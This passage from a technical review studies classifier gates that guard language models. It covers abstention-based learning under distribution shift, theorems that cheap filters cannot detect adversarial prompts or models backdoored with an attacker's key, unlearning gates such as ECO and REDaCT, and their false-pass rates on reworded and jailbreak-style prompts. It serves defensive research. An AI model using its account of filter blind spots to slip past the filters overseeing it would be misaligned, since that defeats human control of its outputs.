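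The learner can use the test inputs to get around this problem. It can abstain in any gap that contains more than, say, 50 test inputs and label everything else permitted. Since the interval lies within one gap, the classifier mislabels at most 50 test inputs. If there are 1,000 test inputs, at most 19 gaps can contain more than 50. With a large training sample, each gap contains very little normal traffic, so abstaining in a few of them has little effect on ordinary users.

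### Few errors on any inputs, few abstentions on normal ones

Goldwasser and colleagues call their framework PQ learning, after the distribution P of the training inputs and the distribution Q of the test inputs. Q can be anything, as long as the same rule determines the correct labels in both. The learner must ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

(share of Q labelled wrongly) + (share of P on which the classifier abstains) ≤ ε

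An abstention does not count as a wrong label. The definition limits abstentions only on normal inputs, because abstaining on every test input may be right if they resemble nothing in the training data. The abstention rate on new traffic, Q, is at most the rate on old traffic, P, plus the total variation distance between the two, the same measure that set the floor on a gate's error rates. If 3% of new requests are in a language that the training data lacked and the rest are as before, the classifier may abstain on an extra 3% of requests. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstentions can fall unevenly on different groups of people. Where the cause is a lack of diversity in the training data, they consider it better to collect more diverse data.

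### How Rejectron works

Their main algorithm, Rejectron, starts from labelled training examples, unlabelled test inputs and a class of candidate rules.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for a candidate rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, leaving out those on which the classifier already abstains.
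3. If there is such a rule, abstain wherever it disagrees with h, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there can be at most 1/ε rounds.

Errors are limited because the true rule is itself a candidate and agrees with h on the training examples. If h still mislabelled more than a share ε of the test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on all of those, and the search could not have stopped. Abstentions are limited because every rule found in step 2 agrees with h on the training examples, so the classifier never abstains on them. Normal future inputs come from the same distribution, so it rarely abstains on those either.

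Unlike El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-risk strategy, Rejectron allows the surviving rules to disagree on a few test inputs. It can therefore keep answering normal requests, but with an error rate of up to ε.

The guarantee holds even if an adversary knows the training data, the classifier h and the algorithm, and replaces any number of test inputs. The adversary can also work out where the classifier will abstain. The guarantee holds because the learner chooses where to abstain after the adversary has committed to the whole batch.

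### How much data the guarantee needs

The amount of data depends on the VC dimension d of the class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. It is 2 for intervals and 1,001 for a linear classifier that reads 1,000 numbers per request. With n labelled examples and n test inputs, Rejectron keeps both the test errors and the normal abstentions below about

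ε = √(2d log₂(2n) / n)

plus a small term that depends on δ. Halving ε takes roughly four times as much data. If the test inputs came from the training distribution, halving the error would take only about twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable for some classes, and that extra labelled examples cannot make up for a shortage of test inputs, or the reverse.

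Under this formula, a 1% bound takes about 830,000 labelled examples for intervals and about 600 million for the linear classifier. A gate needs a much smaller ε, because errors are counted as a share of all requests. In traffic with 100 prohibited requests per million, a gate that passes everything has an error rate of only 0.01%. Rejectron can reduce errors by abstaining more often, but limiting errors to 10 per million and normal abstentions to 0.1% would take the linear classifier about 9 trillion labelled examples. A real classifier might do well with far fewer, but the operator could not use this theorem to prove it.

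### Test inputs and a learnable rule

Goldwasser and colleagues tested whether a method needs to use the test inputs to decide where to abstain. Their experiment used images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. For each letter, an adversary found one misclassified image and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of it. These copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv's system, chooses where to abstain without using test inputs. It abstained on 24% of this test set and had an error rate of 77%, compared with 0.02% on normal letters. When capital letters replaced the copies, its error rate was only 0.8%. Methods that never use the test inputs can therefore handle some naturally unfamiliar inputs but still fail when an adversary repeats an input they misclassify.

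A simplified version of Rejectron trained a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images, and abstained on those that clearly belonged to the test set. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors on both test sets and rarely abstained on normal letters.

The guarantee also requires the true rule to be among the candidate rules and to stay the same. Changes in the operator's policy and dual-use requests both break this condition. If the best candidate rule makes errors on a share η of both the training and the test data, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions both stay below √(η/8). In the earlier dual-use example, the 40 ambiguous prohibited requests put η at 40 per million, so the limit is 0.22%, which is 22 times the share of prohibited requests in that traffic. Random labelling mistakes do less damage, because Rejectron still works with enough additional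 examples if every label is more likely to be right than wrong.

### Cheaper abstentions and faster algorithms

The square root disappears if abstentions have a fixed price instead of a separate limit. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give each error a cost of 1 and each abstention a cost of α, as in Chow's rule. Their method considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses where to abstain so that the loss under the worst of these rules is as small as possible. The expected loss per test input is then at most

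α × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

The first term accounts for abstaining on the part of the new traffic that has no counterpart in the old. The second is the usual term for learning from a finite sample. For the linear classifier above, it falls to 1% with about 5 million examples. A similar bound holds against an adversary who alters some of the test inputs, with the altered share in place of TV.

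This does less for coverage than it seems to. If an abstention is weighted at 1/10,000 of an error, a loss of 10 per million could come entirely from abstaining on 10% of requests. An operator that cares about coverage would have to give abstentions more weight or collect far more data.

Both methods also search through all the candidate rules, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give the first PQ learners that avoid this search for linear classifiers, decision trees and some other classes. These learners abstain in regions where nearly all the test inputs are outliers. For a fixed ε, their running time is a power of the number of features. However, the normal inputs must follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, and for linear classifiers with noisy labels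 the exponent grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which is on the order of 10,000 at ε = 10%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a newer PQ learner that fits its classifier to the training data by polynomial regression.

Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan also study learners that accept or reject an entire test set. A gate operator could use one as an alarm that the old calibration no longer applies. Earlier algorithms could reject a test set because of a negligible shift, which would make the alarm useless. Their 2024 algorithms accept test sets whose total variation distance from the training data is moderate, on the order of ε.

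*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that rejecting whole test sets is as hard as judging individual inputs if the normal inputs can have any distribution. An efficient method of either kind for linear classifiers would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. However, Klivans and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers when the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses. The algorithm requests these labels before any test inputs arrive, and then abstains on test inputs too close to the boundary. A gate operator could do something similar by having experts label prompts written to probe the policy's boundary, although no linear rule is likely to match such a policy exactly.

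### Requests that arrive one at a time

A live gate has to decide on each request before the next one arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models this as a stream of normal inputs into which an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner labels each input or abstains, and then finds out the true label. Its score is the number of wrong labels plus abstentions on normal inputs, while abstentions on inserted inputs don't count.

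Without abstention, an adversary could force an unlimited number of errors even when the rule is a single cut-off on a line. With abstention and a known distribution of normal inputs, the score over T rounds grows only as d² log T, however many inputs the adversary inserts. If the distribution is unknown, the results cover only a few simple classes of rules, and the score grows roughly as √(T log T). For a million requests, the score would be several thousand, ignoring constants. A later thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), corrects parts of the argument for unknown distributions and extends the analysis of a cut-off on a line to noisy labels.

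An operator could estimate the distribution of normal requests from its records, but it could not have experts label every request soon after it arrives. The known-distribution method does not need expert labels for the inputs on which it abstains, but it would still need them for the requests that the gate classifies, which are nearly all of them.

Conversations and long replies add another complication because they unfold in steps. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to a learner that imitates an expert's sequence of actions and can stop partway. The learner continues only while a small set of alternative policies, all consistent with the expert's recorded actions, agree on the next action. Running Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the data needed by the square of the number of steps, or 10,000 for a sequence of 100. SeqRejectron, the paper's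 algorithm, avoids this factor by checking the sequence as a whole. If the expert's choices are partly random, the number of labelled sequences needed rises from about 1/ε² to at least 1/ε³.

Cunningham and colleagues' gate reads a reply in batches and must also determine when to stop. To apply SeqRejectron, its operator would need recordings of sessions under the new conditions in which a reliable expert decided when to stop. Recordings of attackers' sessions with an imperfect gate do not meet this requirement.

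### What an operator could use

These methods are easiest to apply to logged traffic. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an image detector daily over accumulated images and flagging its abstentions for inspection. A gate operator could train a classifier to distinguish last week's requests from the calibration data, and have people review the requests it most confidently identifies as new. A burst of near-copies would stand out even if each one looked harmless by itself. The comparison needs no labels, which helps if privacy rules prevent the operator from labelling a large sample of users' messages.

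An operator can block an offensive image after the fact, but it cannot take back an answer that a user has read. A gate therefore benefits later, when the operator retrains the classifier or makes it abstain on the suspicious region. The PQ guarantee extends to future requests from the same distribution Q, so the change would protect against further attacks of the same kind. If an adversary notices the change and tries something else, that creates a new Q, which the guarantee does not cover.

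Rejectron's guarantee also allows a share ε of errors, so an attack can succeed without violating it. If ε is 10 per million, ten prohibited requests could pass in a batch of a million. That may be acceptable for spam, where the harm depends on volume, but it is poor protection against someone who needs only one answer about a pathogen.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

PQ learning assumes that the gate can compute the rule that separates permitted from prohibited requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a paper that Goldwasser co-authored, study what happens when a filter has too little computing power for that. Their main theorem involves four parties:

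- a language model that produces harmful output for some prompts
- a source of innocent prompts, varied enough that no small set of prompts dominates
- an adversarial source of prompts, which needs about as much computing power as the innocent one
- a filter, which its developer may train on data and on the model's answers, but which has no access to the model's weights in use

The filter has to accept innocent prompts with high probability, since otherwise it could simply reject everything.

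The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a number of computing steps, t, that its creator chooses. Extra processors do not help because each step depends on the last. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed one in 1996. Its security, like that of most cryptography, rests on an unproved conjecture.

Under this assumption, for every source of innocent prompts there is some model and some source of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish these adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. Such a filter's false-pass and false-block rates add up to practically 1. If it blocks 0.1% of the innocent prompts, it blocks about 0.1% of the adversarial ones, which is no better than blocking at random.

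The total variation floor came from information missing from the text. Here the text contains the information, but the filter cannot extract it in the time available. The theorem is therefore compatible with PQ learning, whose guarantee holds against adversaries with unlimited computing power. The rule that identifies the adversarial prompts takes too long to compute, so it is not in any class of rules the filter could use.

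"Significantly faster" has a technical meaning in the conference version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), where the puzzle resists anyone limited to about t^c sequential steps, for some constant c below 1. If the model took a trillion steps (t) and c were 0.9, the barrier would apply to filters with up to about a sixteenth of the model's steps. If c were 0.5, the limit would be a millionth. The theorem therefore does not show that a gate with a tenth or a hundredth of the model's computing power must fail.

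More importantly, it shows that at least one model defeats every weaker filter, and the researchers designed that model to do so. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That example shows that a contrived weakness can matter, but it is weak evidence about any particular gate. In the 2026 version they add that an outside body with no access to a model's internals needs a filter that works on any model, so one counterexample is enough to rule out such a filter. This is a good argument against relying on filters to police models that nobody can inspect.

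The theorem applies less strongly to a company that trained the model itself and can test it together with the gate. In the theorem, the adversarial source takes little computation to run because the model was built to respond to it. The theorem does not establish how much effort an attacker would need against a commercial product, or whether the resulting answers would be useful.

### Changing the premises

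The two versions of the paper also contain related theorems with different assumptions. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. "Polynomial-time" covers essentially every filter that is practical to run, including filters stronger than the model.

| What the filter does | Assumption about the model or the harm | Cryptographic assumption | Filters defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads prompts | A specially designed model | Time-lock puzzles | Those much faster than the model |
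| Reads prompts | The model shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions | All polynomial-time filters |
| Reads prompts | The model has a public key, which the filter also knows | Public-key encryption | All polynomial-time filters |
| Reads prompts and replies | Neither the model nor the filter can measure the harm directly | Time-lock puzzles | All efficient filters, even if slower than the model |
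| Rewrites prompts | A specially designed model | A watermark that survives the rewriting | Efficient filters limited to those edits |

The main theorem does not cover a gate with as much computing power as the model. It assumes a filter "substantially cheaper than the model it guards", as lecture notes from MIT (2026) put it. Ball and colleagues see little point in an equally powerful gate. They argue that a filter that capable could be used instead of the untrusted model, and that the filter itself would also have to be made safe. Their argument fits an operator that distrusts its model, but an operator that mainly distrusts some of its users has a reason to run two equally large models, even though this would roughly double the cost of each request.

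The 2026 version concludes that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". The theorem supports a narrower claim about how long a filter must be able to run on the hardest prompts. It does not establish how a company should divide its budget, and a gate could run a small classifier on most requests and a much larger one on the rest.

The theorem also does not cover gates that read the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The model has already done much of the processing, so even a small classifier may have the information it needs. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, but they do not prove that access is sufficient. A gate that reads activations only while the model processes the prompt cannot use anything the model computes later, while writing its reply.

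A gate that checks replies can catch harmful output even if the prompt looked innocent. The theorem against output filters applies when harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to construct when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Plain instructions for making a pathogen, or a long passage from a copyrighted book, are much closer to the easy case, at least for a classifier with the relevant expertise. The 2026 version of their paper adds that output filters cannot reliably prevent harm if they have less computing power than the people who use the output.

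The theorem about rewriting covers only edits that some watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in text, can survive. The theorem would not apply to a filter that changed prompts more drastically, but such a filter would also be more likely to change what legitimate users had asked.

The secret-key and public-key variants need weaker cryptographic assumptions than time-lock puzzles and defeat even filters that are stronger than the model. But they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, which could happen if someone had tampered with its training or weights before the operator obtained it. Giving the gate more computing power would not solve that problem, so the operator would have to find out where the weights came from and who could have changed them.

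## Experiments: unlearning that relies on a prompt classifier

A small classifier can be an effective gate when prohibited requests look different from permitted ones and the operator controls all access to the model. Machine-unlearning researchers have built and tested several gates under roughly those conditions, without changing the model's weights. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "inference-time unlearning" for methods that alter a model's input or output during use. The later gated methods in this section all cite embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024.

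### How ECO corrupts a flagged prompt

ECO starts from a forget set of examples the model should act as if it had never seen, and a retain set of examples it should still handle normally. The operator then takes four steps.

1. Train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text model with about 125 million parameters, or a Llama model with about a billion.
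2. Choose a threshold on separate labelled prompts. Liu and colleagues either look for a cut-off at which both error rates are low or use conformal calibration.
3. Find out how strongly to corrupt the flagged prompts.
4. In use, pass unflagged prompts to the model unchanged and corrupt the flagged ones.

A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. ECO usually changes only the first number in each list, for example by adding random noise or setting it to zero. The model then answers a garbled version of the question.

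The strength of the corruption, σ, is a single number, and ECO finds it by trial. Let d(σ) be the gap between the model's score on corrupted prompts and the score expected of a model that lacks the knowledge. On questions with four options, the expected score is 25%. At each step, the search tries a slightly higher and a slightly lower strength and moves towards the smaller gap:

new σ = σ − η × [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ

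Here μ is the size of the trial change and η controls how far each step moves. Suppose the model scores 33% at the lower strength and 29% at the higher one. The gaps are 8 and 4 points, so the search raises σ. The search uses only the model's outputs, whereas ordinary training computes gradients through the whole network. For the hazardous-knowledge tests, Liu and colleagues tuned σ on one model with seven billion parameters, using 100 questions written by GPT-4, and reused the value on models with up to 236 billion parameters.

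### Weak unlearning and the case against refusals

ECO aims at weak unlearning, which concerns a model's outputs and not its weights. The gated model should respond to every prompt much as a retained model would, that is, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Liu and colleagues reject stock refusals because a retained model would be very unlikely to give the same reply to every question about the forget set. They accept that such refusals would reduce the risk if the classifier were accurate.

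This reasoning applies better to privacy than to dangerous knowledge. Refusing to discuss a named person can reveal that the operator has removed that person's data, whereas refusing to explain how to modify a pathogen reveals little beyond a policy that the operator may already have published. Corruption, unlike refusal, may also give a fluent wrong answer to someone whose harmless question was flagged by mistake, and that person may have no reason to doubt it.

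TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark, tests for weak unlearning directly. It contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10%, and compare it with a retained model. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the two models prefer wrong answers to right ones. A value near 1 means the test found almost no difference. Liu and colleagues used ECO to forget 10% of the data in a Llama 2 model. Forget quality was 0.97 when they zeroed the embedding entries and 0.58 when they added noise.

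A model can get a high value even if its replies differ from the retained model's. With 1% of the data to forget, the noise version scored 0.92, but it gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.0001, compared with 0.18 for the retained model. Its replies also shared far less wording with the correct answers, with an overlap score of 0.05 compared with 0.38. Anyone comparing the replies could probably have told the two models apart. Zeroing came closer to the retained model on both measures.

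Other researchers have also had less success with ECO. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) retested it on newer Llama models in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. On a measure of forgetting where higher is better, ECO scored between 0.08 and 0.26, while their own method scored at least 0.53. They were testing a competitor to their method, but the result is a reason not to assume that ECO's near-perfect scores carry over to other models and measures.

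Forget quality also penalises replies that leak nothing. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included an idealised filter that detected every sensitive reply and replaced it with "I'm not sure". With this filter, replies on the 1% version of TOFU had no overlap with the correct answers and the model's other abilities were intact, but forget quality on Llama 2 was 0.0002. An operator that only wants to withhold knowledge can ignore that score.

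### Hazardous questions and the comparison with RMU

The WMDP benchmark uses expert-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Liu and colleagues trained ECO's classifier on 300 imitation questions generated by GPT-4, so that it saw no real ones before the evaluation. They measured general ability with MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

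The main comparison was with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which edits the weights. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text pushes the activations in one layer towards a random direction, while other text leaves them close to their original values. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Zephyr-7B.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | General (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
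| Original model | 64.2 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| RMU | 29.7 | 47.1 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| ECO | 24.7 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 58.9 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

RMU hardly changed the chemistry score. Liu and colleagues used weights released by RMU's developers and suggest that the data available for each subject may explain the difference. ECO also did well on larger models. On DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion parameters, it lowered the three hazardous-knowledge scores from 76.5%, 57.4% and 48.9% to between 23% and 27% without changing the MMLU score.

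RMU did more damage when the forget and retain subjects were closely related. After Liu and colleagues used it to remove economics, law and physics, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 74.1% to 37.0%. ECO left that score at 74.1%. Related subjects may depend on the same weights, so an edit aimed at one can harm the other. A gate has no effect on questions it does not flag.

That property also makes ECO's scores easy to predict from the classifier's errors. If a model's normal accuracy is a and corrupted questions are answered at chance, then

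accuracy with the gate = a − (share of questions flagged) × (a − 25)

Each 1% of MMLU questions flagged by mistake would lower the score by about 0.34 points, so a score that stays at 58.9 means the gate flagged less than about 0.3% of the questions. "No loss of utility" is therefore the same finding as a near-zero false-block rate on MMLU, not separate evidence that the method does little harm.

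The same formula allows a comparison between RMU and ECO. RMU loses 1.4 points on MMLU, as much as ECO would lose with a false-block rate of about 4%, and its biology score matches that of ECO with a false-pass rate of about 12%. WMDP is also insensitive to false passes. If ECO's gate missed 5% of the cybersecurity questions, accuracy would rise by only 0.9 points, which is easy to mistake for noise around the 25% expected from guessing.

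An experiment by Turani and colleagues confirms that the gate protects utility. Their method rotates a model's activations away from the forgotten material when a gate fires. With the gate, utility stayed within 0.01 of the original model's. When they applied a fixed version of the rotation to every input on a one-billion-parameter model, utility fell to zero.

### The classifier's errors at different thresholds

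Liu and colleagues report the classifier's errors for three ways of setting its threshold. By default, the classifier flags a prompt if it estimates a probability above 50% that the prompt belongs to the forget set. The table covers the classifier trained on 300 imitation questions and another trained on only 100 biology, 100 cybersecurity and 2 chemistry questions. "General questions" are 41,297 questions from eleven public benchmarks.

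| Training data | Threshold | False passes | False blocks, retain set | False blocks, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 imitation questions | Default | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 300 imitation questions | Tuned | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 300 imitation questions | Conformal | 0.01% | 0.7% | 4.9% |
| Almost no chemistry | Default | 26.8% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| Almost no chemistry | Tuned | 27.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
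| Almost no chemistry | Conformal | 12.5% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

With almost no chemistry in the training data, the classifier let through more than a quarter of the hazardous questions. The conformal version halved that rate by flagging every uncertain prompt, but it also blocked many more harmless prompts, and no threshold made up for the missing examples.

The well-trained classifier's good results on general questions also depend on the threshold. A false-block rate of 4.9% would lower the MMLU score by about 1.7 points if the errors were spread evenly, which is more than RMU's loss. For the classifier that guards law questions, tuning the threshold raised false blocks on general questions from 0.1% to 8.7%. Liu and colleagues had only 10 to 15 real examples of each forget subject in that experiment and added synthetic ones, so the held-out data may have been a poor basis for choosing the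 threshold. Their tuning criterion, low rates of both errors, also ignores how rare prohibited requests are and how much more harm a false pass does than a false block, both of which matter under Chow's rule.

Errors were more common on closely related subjects. The law classifier flagged 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions, which should have lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 points, yet the main results show it unchanged at 74.1%. The two figures may come from different versions of the classifier, since Liu and colleagues retrained it after other researchers found a flaw.

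The flaw arose because each question in the training data followed a line that named its subject, and the classifier had learned to rely on that line instead of the question. Liu and colleagues removed the line and added 3,000 synthetic questions, which greatly reduced false blocks. The problem would affect real users, who do not label their questions, but a test that kept the subject line would not have exposed it.

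The classifier made no errors on TOFU, but Liu and colleagues trained it on the whole forget set, so its false-pass rate of zero shows only that it recognised prompts it had already seen. They argue that this is enough because the forget set fully defines what the model should forget. It would be enough for a company asked to suppress a fixed list of passages, but not for a ban on a subject, where most prohibited requests will be new.

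### Gates that also control the reply

ECO makes one decision per prompt and then lets the model write freely, whereas GUARD, by Deng and colleagues, also restricts what the model can write after a prompt is flagged. GUARD flags prompts using a small neural network whose input is a language model's internal representation of the prompt, averaged over all tokens. For a flagged prompt, GUARD finds the most similar answer in the forget set and bans the phrases that would reveal it. The model keeps seven candidate versions of its reply as it writes, and GUARD discards any version that contains a banned phrase or a word too similar in meaning to one.

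On the 1% version of TOFU, GUARD reached a forget quality of 0.16 with Llama 2, above the benchmark's pass mark of 0.05, and the model's utility did not change. Forget quality fell to 0.00002 on the 5% version and 0.0000006 on the 10% version, both below the pass mark. Part of this drop occurs because a larger sample makes small differences easier to detect.

On a collection of BBC news articles, GUARD removed more than it needed to. The original model scored 63.9 on questions about the forgotten articles. A model trained without those articles scored 33.1, because some answers can be guessed or learned elsewhere, while the original model with GUARD scored 4.9. An unusually low score can reveal which articles the operator wanted to hide. GUARD scored 109.6 on a measure of this kind of leak, where 0 is ideal, although Deng and colleagues caution that the measure is unreliable.

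GUARD's main adjustable threshold is the similarity at which it bans a word. Deng and colleagues set it at 0.5, which gave a forget quality of 0.40 on the small model OPT-2.7B. Raising it to 0.7 lowered forget quality to 0.10, probably because GUARD missed words it should have banned. Lowering it to 0.3 left forget quality at 0.40, but the replies shared only about half as much wording with the correct answers as a retained model's replies did. The test did not vary the cut-off for flagging prompts.

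GUARD can also make errors when it searches the forget set for the right answer. For reworded questions from the 10% version of TOFU, its basic search retrieved the right answer 90.7% of the time. In the remaining cases, GUARD could flag the prompt correctly and still ban the wrong phrases. A slower search that re-ranks the candidates raised the success rate to 96.4%.

### Checking the chain of thought

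Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and these steps can reveal the forgotten fact even when the answer is harmless. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) therefore puts the gate on the model's own text. Its detector, also based on RoBERTa, scores each sentence using the prompt and up to two preceding sentences as context. If the probability of a leak is above 0.5, REDaCT deletes everything from that sentence onwards and inserts a learned sequence of embeddings that steers the model towards saying it does not know. It checks the new text up to three times, then checks the final answer.

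Maccoby and Wang tested REDaCT on a version of TOFU for reasoning models. With an eight-billion-parameter model, no final answer leaked a forgotten fact, and scores for forgetting in the chain of thought ranged from 0.977 to the maximum of 1. Utility was between 0.771 and 0.786, down from 0.787 before unlearning. R²MU, which edits the weights of reasoning models, scored equally well on forgetting, but its text became incoherent on at least 95% of the forget-set questions. Unlike ECO, REDaCT is designed to give a clear refusal, and with this model it did so for every question in the three forget sets.

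On the smallest forget set, both measures of forgetting were perfect at a threshold of 0.5. Lower thresholds reduced utility because the detector flagged harmless sentences. At 0.9, utility rose slightly and forgetting became slightly worse, and above 0.9 the detector missed many leaks. A wide range of thresholds works partly because training pushes the score of every leaking sentence above that of every refusal by a set margin. Scores for unfamiliar sentences may be closer together.

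The detector caught the leak in time in 398 of the 400 chains of thought in the largest forget set. Those 400 include the questions used to train it, so the miss rate on new questions could be higher. A harder test used new questions that each drew on about three of the originals. No final answer leaked in this test either, and the lowest chain-of-thought score was 0.921. These questions were still about the same authors, all of whom appeared in the detector's training data.

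Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the detector's training sentences and judged most of the results, so a kind of leak that it tends to miss could be absent from both the training labels and the reported leaks. GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 94 of 100 final answers, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

### A gate without a trained classifier

GUARD-IT, by Turani and colleagues, is a separate method from GUARD. It sorts the forget set into clusters of similar texts and compares each new prompt with the centre of each cluster. If the similarity to any centre is at least 0.55, the gate fires and the method rotates the model's activations in an early layer. It needs no training, so the operator can add new material in minutes.

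The simple gate misses more forget-set questions. It fired on 86% of them, a false-pass rate of 14%, and on about 1% of unrelated inputs. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, GUARD-IT reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the model's MMLU score fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. Both results are better than RMU's but not as good as ECO's own.

Turani and colleagues also kept the gate and replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. On a one-billion-parameter model with the 1% forget set, the replies had an overlap of 0.80 with the correct answers, compared with 0.50 with the rotation. The small model seems to have failed to follow the instruction much of the time. An operator that wants a refusal should return a fixed reply rather than rely on the model to refuse.

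### Reworded prompts

All these researchers tested their gates on altered prompts. The table gives false-pass rates for questions about TOFU's invented authors.

| Gate | Original wording | Reworded | Jailbreak-style wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO, not trained on altered prompts | 0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| ECO, trained on altered prompts | 0% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| GUARD, 10% forget set | 0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
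| GUARD-IT | 14% | not given | 26% |

Training on altered prompts helped ECO a great deal. Its developers had a language model write harder versions of the prompts for training, then tested ECO on versions written by people. Deng and colleagues trained GUARD on the same kinds of alteration they later tested, so its low rates show how it handles familiar changes.

None of these tests involves someone who studies the gate's decisions and adapts. ECO's threat model assumes that adversaries' prompts come from the same distribution as the training data, so an adversary is statistically the same as an ordinary user asking a prohibited question. Liu and colleagues state that this threat model does not address motivated attackers who target the classifier.

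### What unlearning benchmarks can test

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated their methods on separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. They then made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks. Some changes exposed information that a method had supposedly removed, and others reduced performance on material the method should have kept. Methods were especially fragile when a question depended on both the forget set and the retain set, even loosely.

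ECO makes one decision per prompt. If a user asks about an author the model should forget and a famous author in the same message, ECO must either corrupt the whole message or pass all of it. REDaCT could do better because it checks each sentence separately, but its correction steers the rest of the reply towards a refusal, so the answer about the famous author may be lost as well.

The benchmarks also make the classifier's task easier than in a real service. TOFU's authors are invented, and a list of their names would identify most of the forget-set questions. The total variation distance between the two sets is therefore close to 1, so a gate with almost no errors is theoretically possible. Neither benchmark includes dual-use requests. Near-zero error rates on TOFU show that a classifier can learn to recognise a well-defined topic, but this is not the hardest part of the problem.

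The proportion of hazardous questions is also artificial. About 8.5% of the combined WMDP test, retain and general questions are hazardous. With the tuned threshold and 300 imitation questions for training, about 93% of the classifier's flags on this set would be correct. In a million requests of which 100 were prohibited, the same error rates would produce about 7,000 false blocks and 99 correct ones, so only 1.4% of the flags would be correct. Even this figure assumes that ordinary requests resemble benchmark questions.

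Thaker and colleagues also warn that benchmarks encourage researchers to fit their methods to the test questions, particularly when those questions are the only definition of what the model should forget. ECO's subject-line shortcut is a clear example. A better test of a gate would use permitted requests from real users, including specialists in fields close to the banned subject, and prohibited requests written by people who had not seen the training data.

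### Cost, speed and reversibility

The practical advantages over weight editing are well supported. On a seven-billion-parameter model, ECO's classifier usually added no more than 21 milliseconds per prompt, but on TOFU's forget set a second model that detects names raised the delay to 85 milliseconds. The classifier's computation does not grow with the size of the main model, so its relative overhead is lowest for the largest models. REDaCT added 5.9% to the total response time on forget-set questions and 0.8% on retained ones. However, it checks the chain of thought only after the model has finished writing it, so an operator that normally streams this text to users would have to withhold it until the check is complete.

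Gates also handle repeated requests to forget better than weight edits do. Turani and colleagues split TOFU's 5% forget set into ten parts and removed them one at a time. GUARD-IT's combined score for forgetting and utility stayed constant to two decimal places. Successive weight edits can interfere with each other, and the score fell to zero by the tenth round in eight of sixteen tests of methods that use them. GUARD-IT also remained effective when the researchers compressed the model to lower numerical precision, which can bring back knowledge that a weight edit had suppressed.

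An operator can undo a mistaken block by changing the classifier or deleting an entry from GUARD-IT's store, and this immediately restores the model's full knowledge. The store needs protection because the operator builds it from the material the model is supposed to forget.

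## Experiments: how well guard-model scores hold up on new data

An operator with a broad policy can use a ready-made guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, instead of training a classifier for each topic. The guard's score usually comes from the probabilities it gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe" as its next output. The guard's developer chose its training data, so most of an operator's traffic is new to the guard. A threshold set on other data works on that traffic only if a given score means roughly the same thing in both.

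### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. For a two-way verdict, confidence is the probability of the label the guard chose, so it is always between 50% and 100%. To compute ECE, researchers sort test prompts into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

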